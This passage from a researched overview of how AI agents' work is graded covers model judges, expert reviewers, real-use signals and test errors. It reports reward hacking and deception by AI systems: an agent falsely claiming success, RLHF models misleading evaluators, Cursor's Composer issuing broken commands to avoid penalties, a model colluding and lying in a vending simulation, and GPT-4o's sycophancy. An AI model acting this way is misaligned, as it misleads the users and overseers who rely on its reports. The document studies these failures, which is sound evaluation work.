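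The judge's strictness also depended on the model. When the team regraded 303 workbooks with Claude Fable 5.1, a stronger and more expensive model, scores fell by about 2 points out of 100, but the three agents they compared stayed in the same order.

### Favouring the judge's own family

Critics of model judges point to several systematic biases. The best documented is a preference for work by models from the judge's own family. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), a study of customer complaints, all four judges gave their largest advantage to agents built on their own family of models.

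The bias persists even when the criteria are objective. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had judges predict whether programs would pass particular tests, then ran the tests. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to predict a pass for a failing program of its own as for one written by an unrelated model. This was the most extreme case among 12 judges. Favouritism may not be the whole explanation, because a model that misunderstands a problem when writing a program may misunderstand it again when checking.

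A judge's bias towards its own model family is easy to mismeasure, because that family's answers may be better. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) held the answers fixed and changed the judge. For instance, they tested whether a Qwen judge favoured Qwen's answers more than the other three judges did. A simpler comparison had made Qwen look strongly biased and another model, Yi, almost unbiased. With the answers held fixed, both showed a preference of 7.6 percentage points, and the range across the four families was 3.4 to 8.4. The study used chat answers from older open models, so the size of the effect may not carry over to agents.

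Supporters of model judges reply that a judge's bias towards its own model family often matters less for comparing agents than for scoring them, and that developers can check for it with a second judge. *GAUGE* (2026), a study of agents that carry out tasks for users, found that a Claude judge favoured Claude agents by about 0.75 points on a seven-point scale, relative to a GPT judge. But the two judges ranked the agents almost identically, with a correlation of 0.92. Poeltl and colleagues found no sign of the bias in their spreadsheet study. An agent built on Fable 5.1 trailed one built on GPT-6 Astra by 11.3 points with the OpenAI judge and by 11.6 points with Fable 5.1 as the judge.

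### Accepting the agent's account

Judges also tend to believe what agents write about their own work. Lù and colleagues describe an agent that had to apply a search filter, failed several times, and then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and marked the attempt as a success. The judges tested in the OSReward study were similarly lenient. They accepted failed attempts far more often than they rejected successful ones, and gave more weight to the agent's narrative than to the screenshots. This weakness is more serious in training, where an agent can learn to write convincing reports.

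*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge, built at Google and the University of Hong Kong, that gives the agent's claims less weight than other evidence. The judge can inspect the machine after the attempt, and its software labels each piece of evidence by source. Reading a file or querying a database can show that a requirement is met, but the agent's completion message can only suggest where to look. The judge marks a requirement as unmet only if two separate checks refute it, and abstains if the evidence is inconclusive.

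The table compares VeriCUA with an ordinary judge that reads the trajectory. Both use the same model. The reference verdicts come from the benchmarks' own tests, and abstentions count as fails.

| Environment | Ordinary judge: false positives | VeriCUA: false positives | Ordinary judge: good work passed | VeriCUA: good work passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone apps) | 15.4% | 7.7% | 69.7% | 87.9% |
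| OSWorld (desktop tasks) | 27.9% | 13.9% | 75.0% | 71.3% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 24.8% | 5.4% | 60.0% | 60.0% |

VeriCUA also rejected about 80% of the false reports of completion. It abstained on 18% to 30% of attempts, so a developer who needs a verdict on every attempt would need another way to judge the rest. In two of the three environments, it passed at least as much good work as the ordinary judge, so its lower false-positive rates did not come from failing everything doubtful.

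### Inventing requirements

A model that writes a rubric may add requirements that the user never stated. One task in the Microsoft study was to find a live music event on Eventbrite and then songs by the artists on Spotify. An early rubric also required ticket information, a link to the event and Spotify addresses, so an agent could do everything the user asked and still fail. Rosset and colleagues call these added requirements phantom criteria. To prevent them, they instruct the model to include only what the task requires. They informally estimate that better rubrics accounted for about half of the verifier's improvement in kappa.

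VeriCUA's judge inspects the application before writing the rubric, because a model that doesn't know how a program stores notes may require a file that never existed. This gives up some of the protection that Rosset and colleagues get from writing the rubric without seeing the attempt. To compensate, VeriCUA requires that every mandatory criterion follow from the user's instruction. The judge can use what it learns about the application to decide where to look for a saved note, but it can't make a particular folder a condition of success.

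People can write the criteria once for recurring work, although each new field needs its own list. MBABench-2.0 uses one fixed list of criteria for all its tasks. Every agent also receives a set of house standards covering conventions such as whether costs appear as negative numbers, so it is less likely to fail over a convention it had no way to know.

### Panels and shared mistakes

An obvious remedy for the faults of one judge is to take a vote among several. This works well only if they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Each question had labels from 100 people. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, the number of independent votes that *k* judges are worth is

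effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ).

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On a second set of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 points.

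Kohli's questions are short and often ambiguous, so the result may not hold for agents' work, where a judge can look up evidence. Panels can help even when they contain few independent votes. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product data for online shops, used a panel of 21 combinations of models and prompts. The panel was worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but it still outperformed each of its members. Errors were more strongly correlated within a family of models (0.53) than across families (0.34), so adding a new family helps more than adding a new prompt. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of five families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it.

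Another option is to vary the evidence instead of the model. VeriCUA ran its judge several times on the same phone tasks and combined the verdicts. Repeating the default check, which reads files and other stored data, gave modest gains. Replacing one repeat with a run that could also view screenshots improved agreement with the reference verdicts and left fewer attempts undecided.

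## The case for expert human reviewers

Researchers usually check model judges against human judgments, and advocates of expert review would check tests the same way. They consider an agent's work successful if a competent person who would have to use it or take responsibility for it would accept it.

Experts can also catch faults that a rubric leaves out. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tried grading each freelance project with a detailed rubric. They found that work, especially design work, could satisfy the rubric and still fall short of professional standards, so they asked people to judge each piece as a whole.

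The most direct form of expert review is to have the people who need the work grade it. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and held the results to the same standards as human work. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong (2026) tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

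Benchmarks that cover many occupations have to recruit experts to stand in for the user, and they differ in what they ask those experts.

### Blind comparison with a professional's work

OpenAI's GDPval compares several pieces of work to determine which is best. To build it, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, who wrote 1,320 tasks across 44 occupations. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a price quote as a spreadsheet. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average.

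For 220 of the tasks, an expert in the occupation receives the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, then ranks them and explains why. One of the pieces is a professional's. The main result is the share of comparisons in which the model's work wins or ties. The best model in the original study, Claude Opus 4.1, reached 47.6%. By February 2026 the top score was 74% (60% wins and 14% ties), by GPT-5.2 Pro, according to Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

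A 74% score doesn't mean that 74% of the work was usable. A model can win with a mediocre spreadsheet if the one it's compared with is also mediocre, and it can lose with a usable one if the other is excellent.

The experts also cared about presentation. Opus 4.1, which came first, stood out for layout and formatting, while GPT-5 stood out for accuracy. Brand and Burnham complain that little is known about how the graders are led to think like a paying customer instead of reacting to superficial features. Customers react to presentation too, and may well reject a slide deck with overlapping text. But a client who later found a wrong total in a well-formatted spreadsheet would change their mind, and a grader who missed the error has no later opportunity to revise the grade.

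### Acceptance by a client

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI developed, uses an absolute standard. Most of its 240 projects are jobs that freelancers had already completed, including 3D models, animations, floor plans and music. On average, they took the freelancers 29 hours and cost $633.

An evaluator gets the client's brief, the input files, the agent's work and, as a reference, the freelancer's work. The evaluator decides whether a "reasonable client" would accept the agent's work as the commissioned job, and whether it satisfies the brief as well as the reference does. Three people evaluate each project independently and the majority decides. The team also audits the passes, because a few false positives would badly distort a pass rate near zero.

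The best agent passed 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Some of the rise may come from a better setup, since the newer agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised drafts as a demanding client would.

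In February 2026, the top score was about 4% on this benchmark and 74% on GDPval, though both had experts compare the agent's work with a professional's. Brand and Burnham attribute the low scores on this benchmark to its longer projects and to models' weakness at multimedia work. We therefore learn little from hearing that experts approved an agent's work unless we also know what the work was.

The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace its evaluators with an AI judge that opens both pieces of work in real applications. The team tuned its threshold on four earlier models, so that its overall pass rate matched the 3.3% that people gave. Then they ran it on newer models:

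| Agent | Passed by people | Passed by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

If the human verdicts are right, the judge passed at least 12% of GPT-5.5's bad work, but at most a little over 3% of the earlier models' bad work. It still ranked the models almost correctly, with a correlation of 0.90.

One architecture project suggests why the judge was so lenient. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but the 3D model it supposedly showed was malformed. To catch this, an evaluator has to open the 3D file and inspect the geometry, which AI judges are still bad at. The result is good evidence for keeping people involved even after a judge has matched them once, since a new agent can fail in ways earlier ones didn't.

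### Whether a maintainer would merge it

In open-source software, a project's maintainers decide which changes to accept. They consider more than whether the code works, and experiments by the evaluator METR found that they would reject many patches from models that score well on tests. In *Introducing FrontierCode* (2026), Lu, Pan and colleagues at Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, tried to turn maintainers' standards into automatic grading.

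More than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks and the criteria, spending over 40 hours on each task. The original set has 150 tasks. Some criteria are blocking, meaning the maintainer would refuse a change that failed one. A solution that fails any blocking criterion scores 0. Any other solution's score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets.

Ordinary tests check that the code works. Other programs check that the project still builds and that the agent changed only the files it needed to. If the agent wrote its own tests, the grader runs them on the original, broken code, where they should fail. A model judge reads the change for qualities such as readability and good design. When a task has many valid solutions, a model adapts the tests to the names the agent chose, so a good solution doesn't fail because its function names differ from the ones in the tests.

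One task is to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a project. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and the rest straight to the error output. The user would see the same text. But if someone later changed where the function sends its warnings, the remaining lines would still go to the error output, so the solution fails a blocking criterion. A test of the program's current behaviour would miss this problem. The criterion reflects one expert's standard, and another maintainer might have merged the change anyway and tidied it up later.

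Each author checks the criteria by acting as a lazy or dishonest programmer and trying to pass with a bad solution. The author also writes a valid solution that differs from the reference and should pass, and four solutions intended to get different scores between 0 and 100%. Reviewers then check the task and often send it back.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) raised the standard in October with larger tasks and 43% more blocking criteria. It also puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, if the request mentions a bug in one place and the same bug exists in related code, the agent has to fix both. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous version, and Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 49.1% for Fable 5.2, the best in its comparison. That is an average score,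 not the share of changes a maintainer would merge. At least 49.1% of its changes must have cleared every blocking criterion, because no solution can score more than 100%.

In 80% of the new tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project adopted. Checks often found edge cases that the project's change missed, and in one audit an agent found a security hole in the adopted code. So an expert's ordinary approval is not a very high standard either. FrontierCode's standard is closer to what a maintainer would want after 40 hours of thought, which may be stricter than anything the project enforces in practice.

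The three benchmarks use their experts at different points:

| Benchmark | Standard | Who gives each verdict | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | At least as good as a professional's work | Experts in the occupation | Over an hour per comparison |
| Remote Labor Index | A reasonable client would accept it | Three trained evaluators, by majority | 11.4 minutes per evaluation |
| FrontierCode | The maintainer would merge it | Tests, other programs and a model judge | Over 40 hours per task, none per attempt |

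With a written standard, grading each further attempt takes little work, but the expert loses the chance to notice a fault that the standard doesn't list.

### What review costs

GDPval collected nine comparisons per task for each model, or 1,980 across its 220 tasks. At over an hour each, these take about a year of full-time expert work per model. Fifty experts could finish in a week, if the organisers could find fifty with the right mix of occupations. The Remote Labor Index takes less time, about 140 hours per agent at 11.4 minutes per verdict, but a million verdicts at that rate would still take 190,000 hours. Most large training runs therefore can't rely on people to give verdicts directly. For research, human reviewers can still cover a broad range of work. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) gathered over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers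 on more than 6,000 text-based tasks.

Long projects are also hard to review well. Spending 11 minutes on a project that took 29 hours is reasonable if the faults are obvious, and in 2025 many were. Evaluators found corrupt or unusable files in 17.6% of the agents' work and missing pieces in 35.7%. One agent delivered an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one. A reviewer can fail a project for a single fault like that, but has to check everything before passing it. Review should therefore get slower as agents improve, and Mazeika and colleagues expect evaluators to agree less often as the work becomes more complex. They suggest using more experienced evaluators and allowing more time per project, both of which cost more.

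The Remote Labor Index leaves out back-end programming, which is hard to inspect on the benchmark's web platform, and search-engine optimisation, whose results take time to appear. Benchmarks built on expert review therefore favour work that people can inspect quickly. Test-based benchmarks have a similar bias towards work that code can check.

### Disagreement and calibration

Study designers have several ways to make reviewers more consistent. GDPval hides who made each piece of work, but the writing can still reveal it. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but didn't change the style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. The Remote Labor Index tells evaluators which piece is the freelancer's, because the freelancer's work sets the standard. This gives all evaluators the same reference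 point, but it can't prevent prejudice against AI work.

Using several raters shows how much they disagree. On GDPval, experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. On the Remote Labor Index, evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time about whether a project passed, but much of that agreement could be chance because almost every project failed. If each evaluator passed 5% of projects, for example, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be only about 0.41. When asked which of two agents did better, with ties allowed, the evaluators agreed 56.9% of the time. They chose opposite winners only 5.9% of the time, so most of the disagreement was about whether either agent did better.

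Advocates of expert review reply that noise of this kind can be measured and corrected. Suppose every GDPval comparison has a right answer, there are no ties, and each expert independently gets it wrong at the same rate. Agreement of 71% then implies an error rate of 17.6%, since

0.176² + 0.824² = 0.71.

*J* is therefore about 0.65. If the same error rate held for GPT-5.2 Pro, the usual correction would raise its 74% to (0.74 − 0.176) / 0.65, or about 87%. Random mistakes would have made the better competitor look closer to the worse one. A majority vote of three such experts would be wrong 8.2% of the time instead of 17.6%.

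The correction's weak point is its assumption that there is a right answer. If one expert prefers a short quote and another a detailed one, neither has made a mistake. The uncorrected 74% is then the better figure, because it estimates how often a professional would be at least as happy with the model's work. An agreement rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers differ because of mistakes or preferences, but adjudication can if they give reasons. A reviewer who hears "the total in row 40 is wrong" will usually concede, while one who hears "I'd have made it shorter" may not. Fatigue is easier to measure. Organisers can slip work with a settled verdict into the queue at the start and end of a session and compare reviewers' error rates.

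### Reviewers who are persuaded

All these corrections work best on random errors. The more serious worry is that agents learn what impresses reviewers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people are likely to approve. On question-answering and programming tasks, models trained this way learned to persuade evaluators even when their answers were wrong.

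For comparison, the researchers also trained a model with rewards only for correct answers or programs that passed every test. Correctness went up, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the questions, the reward didn't encourage good explanations, and evaluators often marked themselves unsure. People could approve wrong answers that were persuasive, and could also hesitate over right answers that were badly explained.

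Those models were much weaker than today's, and an expert with an hour and the source files is harder to fool than someone who reads an answer and an explanation. But GPT-5.5's bathroom picture would probably have fooled an expert who looked only at the picture.

Adding reviewers doesn't help much here, because the same persuasive report can mislead all of them. An error rate measured on last year's agents doesn't help much either if this year's agents have learned to write better reports. The 2024 researchers could measure how far approval had diverged from correctness only because their tasks had known answers. When expert opinion is the only standard, nobody can tell a shared mistake from a correct verdict until someone uses the work and it fails.

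## The case for signals from real use

Some researchers conclude that it is better to observe how an agent's work turns out in use than to predict it with tests, model judges or human reviewers.

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, make this argument about training. They call a reward "human prejudgement" when an expert judges an agent's action without seeing its consequences. They say such rewards usually put an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because the agent can't discover a strategy the expert fails to appreciate. AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, found strategies that changed how people play. An expert scoring each move might have marked down some of those strategies.

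Silver and Sutton want "grounded" rewards, which are signals from the agent's environment. A health assistant's reward could depend on the user's resting heart rate and sleep, a language tutor's on exam results, and a materials scientist's on measured tensile strength. People can also supply grounded rewards by reporting the consequences of what an agent does. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can say whether it was tasty, which Silver and Sutton consider a better guide than an expert's opinion of the recipe.

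A single signal rarely captures what a person wants, so Silver and Sutton suggest a second neural network that chooses and combines signals to suit the user's goal. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. The user's reported satisfaction would adjust the combination over time. They think this would often allow people to correct a bad reward by trial and error, though they admit there is no guarantee. A reply, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, disputes that Silver and Sutton know how to make powerful agents of this kind follow human wishes. The proposal also depends heavily on satisfaction reports, which have their own faults.

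### Four kinds of signal

Signals from use differ in how much of the outcome they capture, and those that capture more generally cost more to collect.

| What the signal measures | Examples | Cost to collect | What else moves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate approval | Ratings, accepted suggestions | Very little | Flattery, and who bothers to respond |
| Acceptance | Merges, purchases | Little, since people make these decisions anyway | The type of task, who submitted the work, and whether anyone checked it |
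| Survival | Code that stays in place, customers who return | Months of tracking | Neglect, habit and a lack of alternatives |
| Final results | Revenue, profit | Months of operation, with real money at risk | The market, help from people, and dishonest dealing |

### Training on the Tab key

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains models on whether users immediately accept their output. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept it. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, which gives Cursor far more judgments than it could pay reviewers to make.

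Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. Suppose the model should make a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance, *p*, is at least 25%. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and silence 0. The expected reward for making a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

which is positive only when *p* is above 25%. The model therefore learns when to stay silent as well as what to suggest. The method needs data from the current version of the model, so Cursor releases a new version to users, collects their responses and trains again, in a cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours.

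The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and saw fewer that they didn't want.

The signal is crude, however. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a similar open-source system that records a rejection if the programmer makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. It may therefore count a good suggestion as rejected because the programmer stopped to think about it.

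Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, its coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can use people's responses to the agent to produce a new version about every five hours. Cursor still runs its own tests on each version before release. In a comparison conducted with users, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

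Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. Cursor discarded attempts that contained an invalid command, so the agent learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it didn't write. The team fixed both problems. It argues that cheating is harder to get away with in real use, because users who need something done will notice. But the team caught the excessive questions through monitoring, so other checks were still needed alongside user reactions.

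### What a merge measures

Merging a pull request is a more considered decision than pressing a key, and GitHub's public records make merges easy to study. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) collected 932,791 pull requests that five coding agents had opened by August 2025. A later version of the dataset has 2.7 million. Many studies use a subset of 33,596 pull requests from projects with more than 100 stars, a rough measure of popularity on GitHub.

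In this subset, projects merged 71.5% of the pull requests, closed 21.6% without merging and left 6.9% open, according to *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026). The merge rate was 82.6% for OpenAI's Codex, 53.8% for Devin and 43.0% for GitHub Copilot. The overall merge rate mostly reflects Codex, which opened 21,799 of the pull requests. The combined merge rate for the other agents works out to about 51%.

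These rates don't reliably rank the agents. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, counted only closed pull requests in popular Python projects, up to November 2025. In their data, projects merged 69% of Copilot's pull requests and 38% of Devin's, which reverses the order of the two agents.

Merge rates also vary with the type of task. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports rates of 84% for documentation, 64% for bug fixes and 55% for performance improvements. An agent given mostly documentation work will look better than one given harder problems.

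The person who decides whether to merge an agent's work may also be the person who asked for it. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,262 performance fixes by six agents. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code usually open pull requests from their operator's account, and that operator did the merging in 81% to 95% of merged cases. Copilot and Devin open theirs from bot accounts, so someone else has to merge them. Self-merging can't explain all the differences in acceptance rates between agents, since Cursor had the highest rate of self-merging but an acceptance rate of only 42%.

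Operators who merged their own agent's fix often did so within an hour, and 97% of those quick merges had no written human comment. In one case, the owner of an audio project merged a fix after four minutes. It was supposed to store a calculation for reuse, but it never filled in a field it relied on, so the program kept repeating the calculation when it drew from decoded audio.

A project's history with agents was a better predictor of whether it accepted an agent's fix than most features of the fix itself. The acceptance rate was 33% in projects that had merged few of their other agent pull requests and 84% in those that had merged most. This could be favouritism, but maintainers may also have learned which agents do good work for them.

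A rejection can be just as hard to interpret. Qi and colleagues found no stated reason for 61% of rejections. Devin closed 37 of its own pull requests after a period of inactivity, and 26 of them had no human comment.

The team reran 30 merged fixes to see whether they worked. Eighteen delivered the claimed improvement, 3 fell short of it, and 9 gave no significant gain or made the program slower. Of the 23 rejected fixes that the team could run, 6 fully delivered the claimed improvement and 4 partly did. The team chose the two samples differently and judged them by different rules, so these numbers can't give a reliable *J* for merging. They do show that judging fixes by whether they were merged can produce both false positives and false negatives.

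The meaning of a merge also changes over time. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of agents' pull requests merged without review fell from over 50% early in its data to about 12% by February 2026, close to the 14% for humans' pull requests. A constant merge rate over that period could mean that agents were passing a stricter check.

Researchers can remove some of these confounders by comparing agent pull requests with human ones from the same authors and projects. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study that did this for Claude Code and found that the agent's pull requests were merged less often.

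### Whether the code lasts

Months of use are a longer test of code than the four minutes someone might take to merge it. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed code in 182 projects for a year. Developers changed or removed agents' lines at about the same overall rate as human lines, but the rate of corrective changes, such as bug fixes, was 46% higher for agents' code, a difference that a merge rate would not show.

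But survival is hard to measure. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, analysed the same 854,139 lines in 88 ways. They used hazard ratios, which compare how quickly people change agents' code and human code. A ratio below 1 means the agents' code lasts longer.

For Devin, the ratio was 0.90 when each line counted equally and 1.19 when each pull request counted equally. Devin's code looked durable when counted by line largely because one pull request contained 41.7% of Devin's lines, and developers had changed only 4.8% of that pull request.

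Treating lines from the same project as independent also made the results less reliable, since one commit can change many lines. Under that assumption, developers changed Devin's code sooner than human code in 15 of 22 comparisons across projects. When the team allowed for the dependence, this was true in only 3, about as many as when they shuffled the labels at random. Code from agents that work under closer human supervision, mostly Copilot, tended to last longer than human code, and this result was steadier than the one for Devin.

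The team also reran Xia and Miller's comparison of corrective changes on its own data. The hazard ratio was 0.68 when the team identified corrections mainly by keywords and 1.37 when it used language models, and neither differed significantly from 1. The finding that agents' code needs more fixes is therefore plausible but unsettled.

Even a perfect measure of code survival would be an ambiguous sign of quality, because people may change good code as they build on it and may leave bad code in place because nobody uses it.

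### Scored by money

Profit seems to avoid these ambiguities, since it depends on costs as well as sales. In Vending-Bench 2, a test from the AI testing company Andon Labs, an agent runs a simulated vending business for a year and deals with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and refund requests. The score is the agent's final bank balance, averaged over five runs. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000.

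In a competitive version of a vending machine simulation in summer 2026, three models ran rival machines and could email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) adds that the model made price-fixing agreements while secretly cutting its own prices, broke 11 agreements and lied to suppliers. A score based only on the final balance rewards this conduct if it pays within the simulated year, but a real business that acted this way might later face lawsuits or lose its suppliers.

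The simulation is also a test, even though its score is in dollars. Its designers decide how suppliers and customers behave, so they can leave out consequences, as any test designer can.

Trials with real shops avoid this problem but are harder to interpret. IntuitionLabs describes Project Vend, in which Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run a small office shop in San Francisco in 2025. The shop lost money at first, partly because of a bad discount scheme. In another trial, at a newspaper's offices, an agent with $1,000 bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke, according to Futurism.

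Those losses are good evidence that the agents weren't ready to run a shop alone, but a profit would be harder to credit to the agent. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies, where people would restock them for a fee. Customers there may find an AI shopkeeper amusing, and may buy more from it or try harder to trick it than other customers would.

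### When only some users rate

Ratings have a different problem, which is that most people don't leave them. Suppose two agents each do 1,000 jobs, and that 30% of delighted users give five stars, 40% of angry users give one star, and nobody else leaves a rating.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Job succeeded, user delighted | 100 | 250 |
| Job succeeded, user content | 600 | 350 |
| Job failed, user disappointed | 200 | 350 |
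| Job failed, user angry | 100 | 50 |
| True success rate | 70% | 60% |
| Five-star ratings | 30 | 75 |
| One-star ratings | 40 | 20 |
| Average rating | 2.7 | 4.2 |

Agent B fails more often but has a much better average rating, perhaps because its messages are charming when it succeeds and apologetic when it fails. Collecting ten times as many ratings would make both averages more precise but no less misleading. If the company knew how often delighted and angry users leave ratings, it could work out how many of each there were, but it still wouldn't know whether the jobs succeeded for everyone else.

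A small random survey would work better. If the company asked 200 randomly chosen users of agent A and all of them answered accurately, it would estimate the success rate to within about 6 percentage points, 95% of the time. But getting everyone to answer is difficult.

### What random assignment repairs

In a randomised comparison, or A/B test, a company randomly assigns each user to one of two versions of a product. The groups then have similar users and tasks on average, so a difference in results probably comes from the versions.

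Randomly assigning tasks between two coding agents would remove much of the confounding in merge rates, because neither agent would tend to get more documentation work or more lenient projects. But it wouldn't remove differences that come with the product, such as whether the pull request opens under the operator's name.

Random assignment also wouldn't fix the ratings in the example above. Agents A and B would still average 2.7 and 4.2, because the agents affect who leaves a rating. A company can avoid this by comparing something it observes for every user or every piece of work, such as Cursor's measure of whether edits persist.

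Such tests can require a lot of usage data. Suppose 60% of edits persist and a new version raises that by 2.28%, to about 61.4%. A standard test would need about 20,000 edits in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the change, and more if edits by the same user tend to have the same outcome. A popular code editor can easily collect that many, but an agent that prepares a few dozen annual reports cannot.

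A fair comparison can also favour the wrong version if the signal is poor, or if harm takes longer to appear than the test lasts.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI let favourable signals from users outweigh other evidence when it updated GPT-4o, then a leading chat model in ChatGPT. The new version, released over 24 and 25 April 2025, flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

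OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trains its models with several reward signals, including whether answers are correct and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI considers the ratings signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but ratings can favour agreeable answers. The company believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The new signal was therefore probably one of several causes.

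Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual evaluations. The results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations required for release measured flattery. OpenAI also ran an A/B test with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company gave more weight to the positive results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

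Because it assigned users randomly, the A/B test may have correctly measured their preference for the new version, but it couldn't show whether that version was good for them. The test and the new reward also shared a weakness, since both relied partly on users' immediate approval.

Wider use quickly exposed the problem. OpenAI monitored early usage, user feedback and internal signals over the weekend, and by Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

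OpenAI proposed two remedies. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Users would still judge the model, but after more time. In the later account, it promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release even when A/B tests look good, which would let expert testers overrule users.

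## How often recorded passes and failures are wrong

All sides accept that evaluators make mistakes, but they disagree about whether the mistakes are few enough to tolerate or common enough to change which agent looks best. Most of the evidence concerns tests, because benchmark developers often publish their grading code and the agents' trajectories, which lets outsiders check the verdicts.

### Tests that require too much

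In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. This set should have had few wrong failures, because the review removed tasks that seemed likely to cause them. *RoboBugBench* (2026) points out that the review looked only for tests that wrongly reject good patches.

Many such tests remained. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, covering 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked any problems they flagged. The reviewers found material flaws in the tests or descriptions of 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

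In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow because they required one particular implementation. One task is to make the diagram generator in pylint, a tool that checks Python code, read type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the original programmer created while fixing the problem. The task description doesn't mention this function, so a working fix that uses another name fails as soon as the tests load. SWE-bench's builders had tried to filter out such tasks.

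In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide because they checked behaviour the description didn't ask for. For example, one pull request to sympy, a mathematics library, fixed three separate problems with the same function. The task describes only one of them, a missing root, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the missing root correctly but failed the tests for the other two problems.

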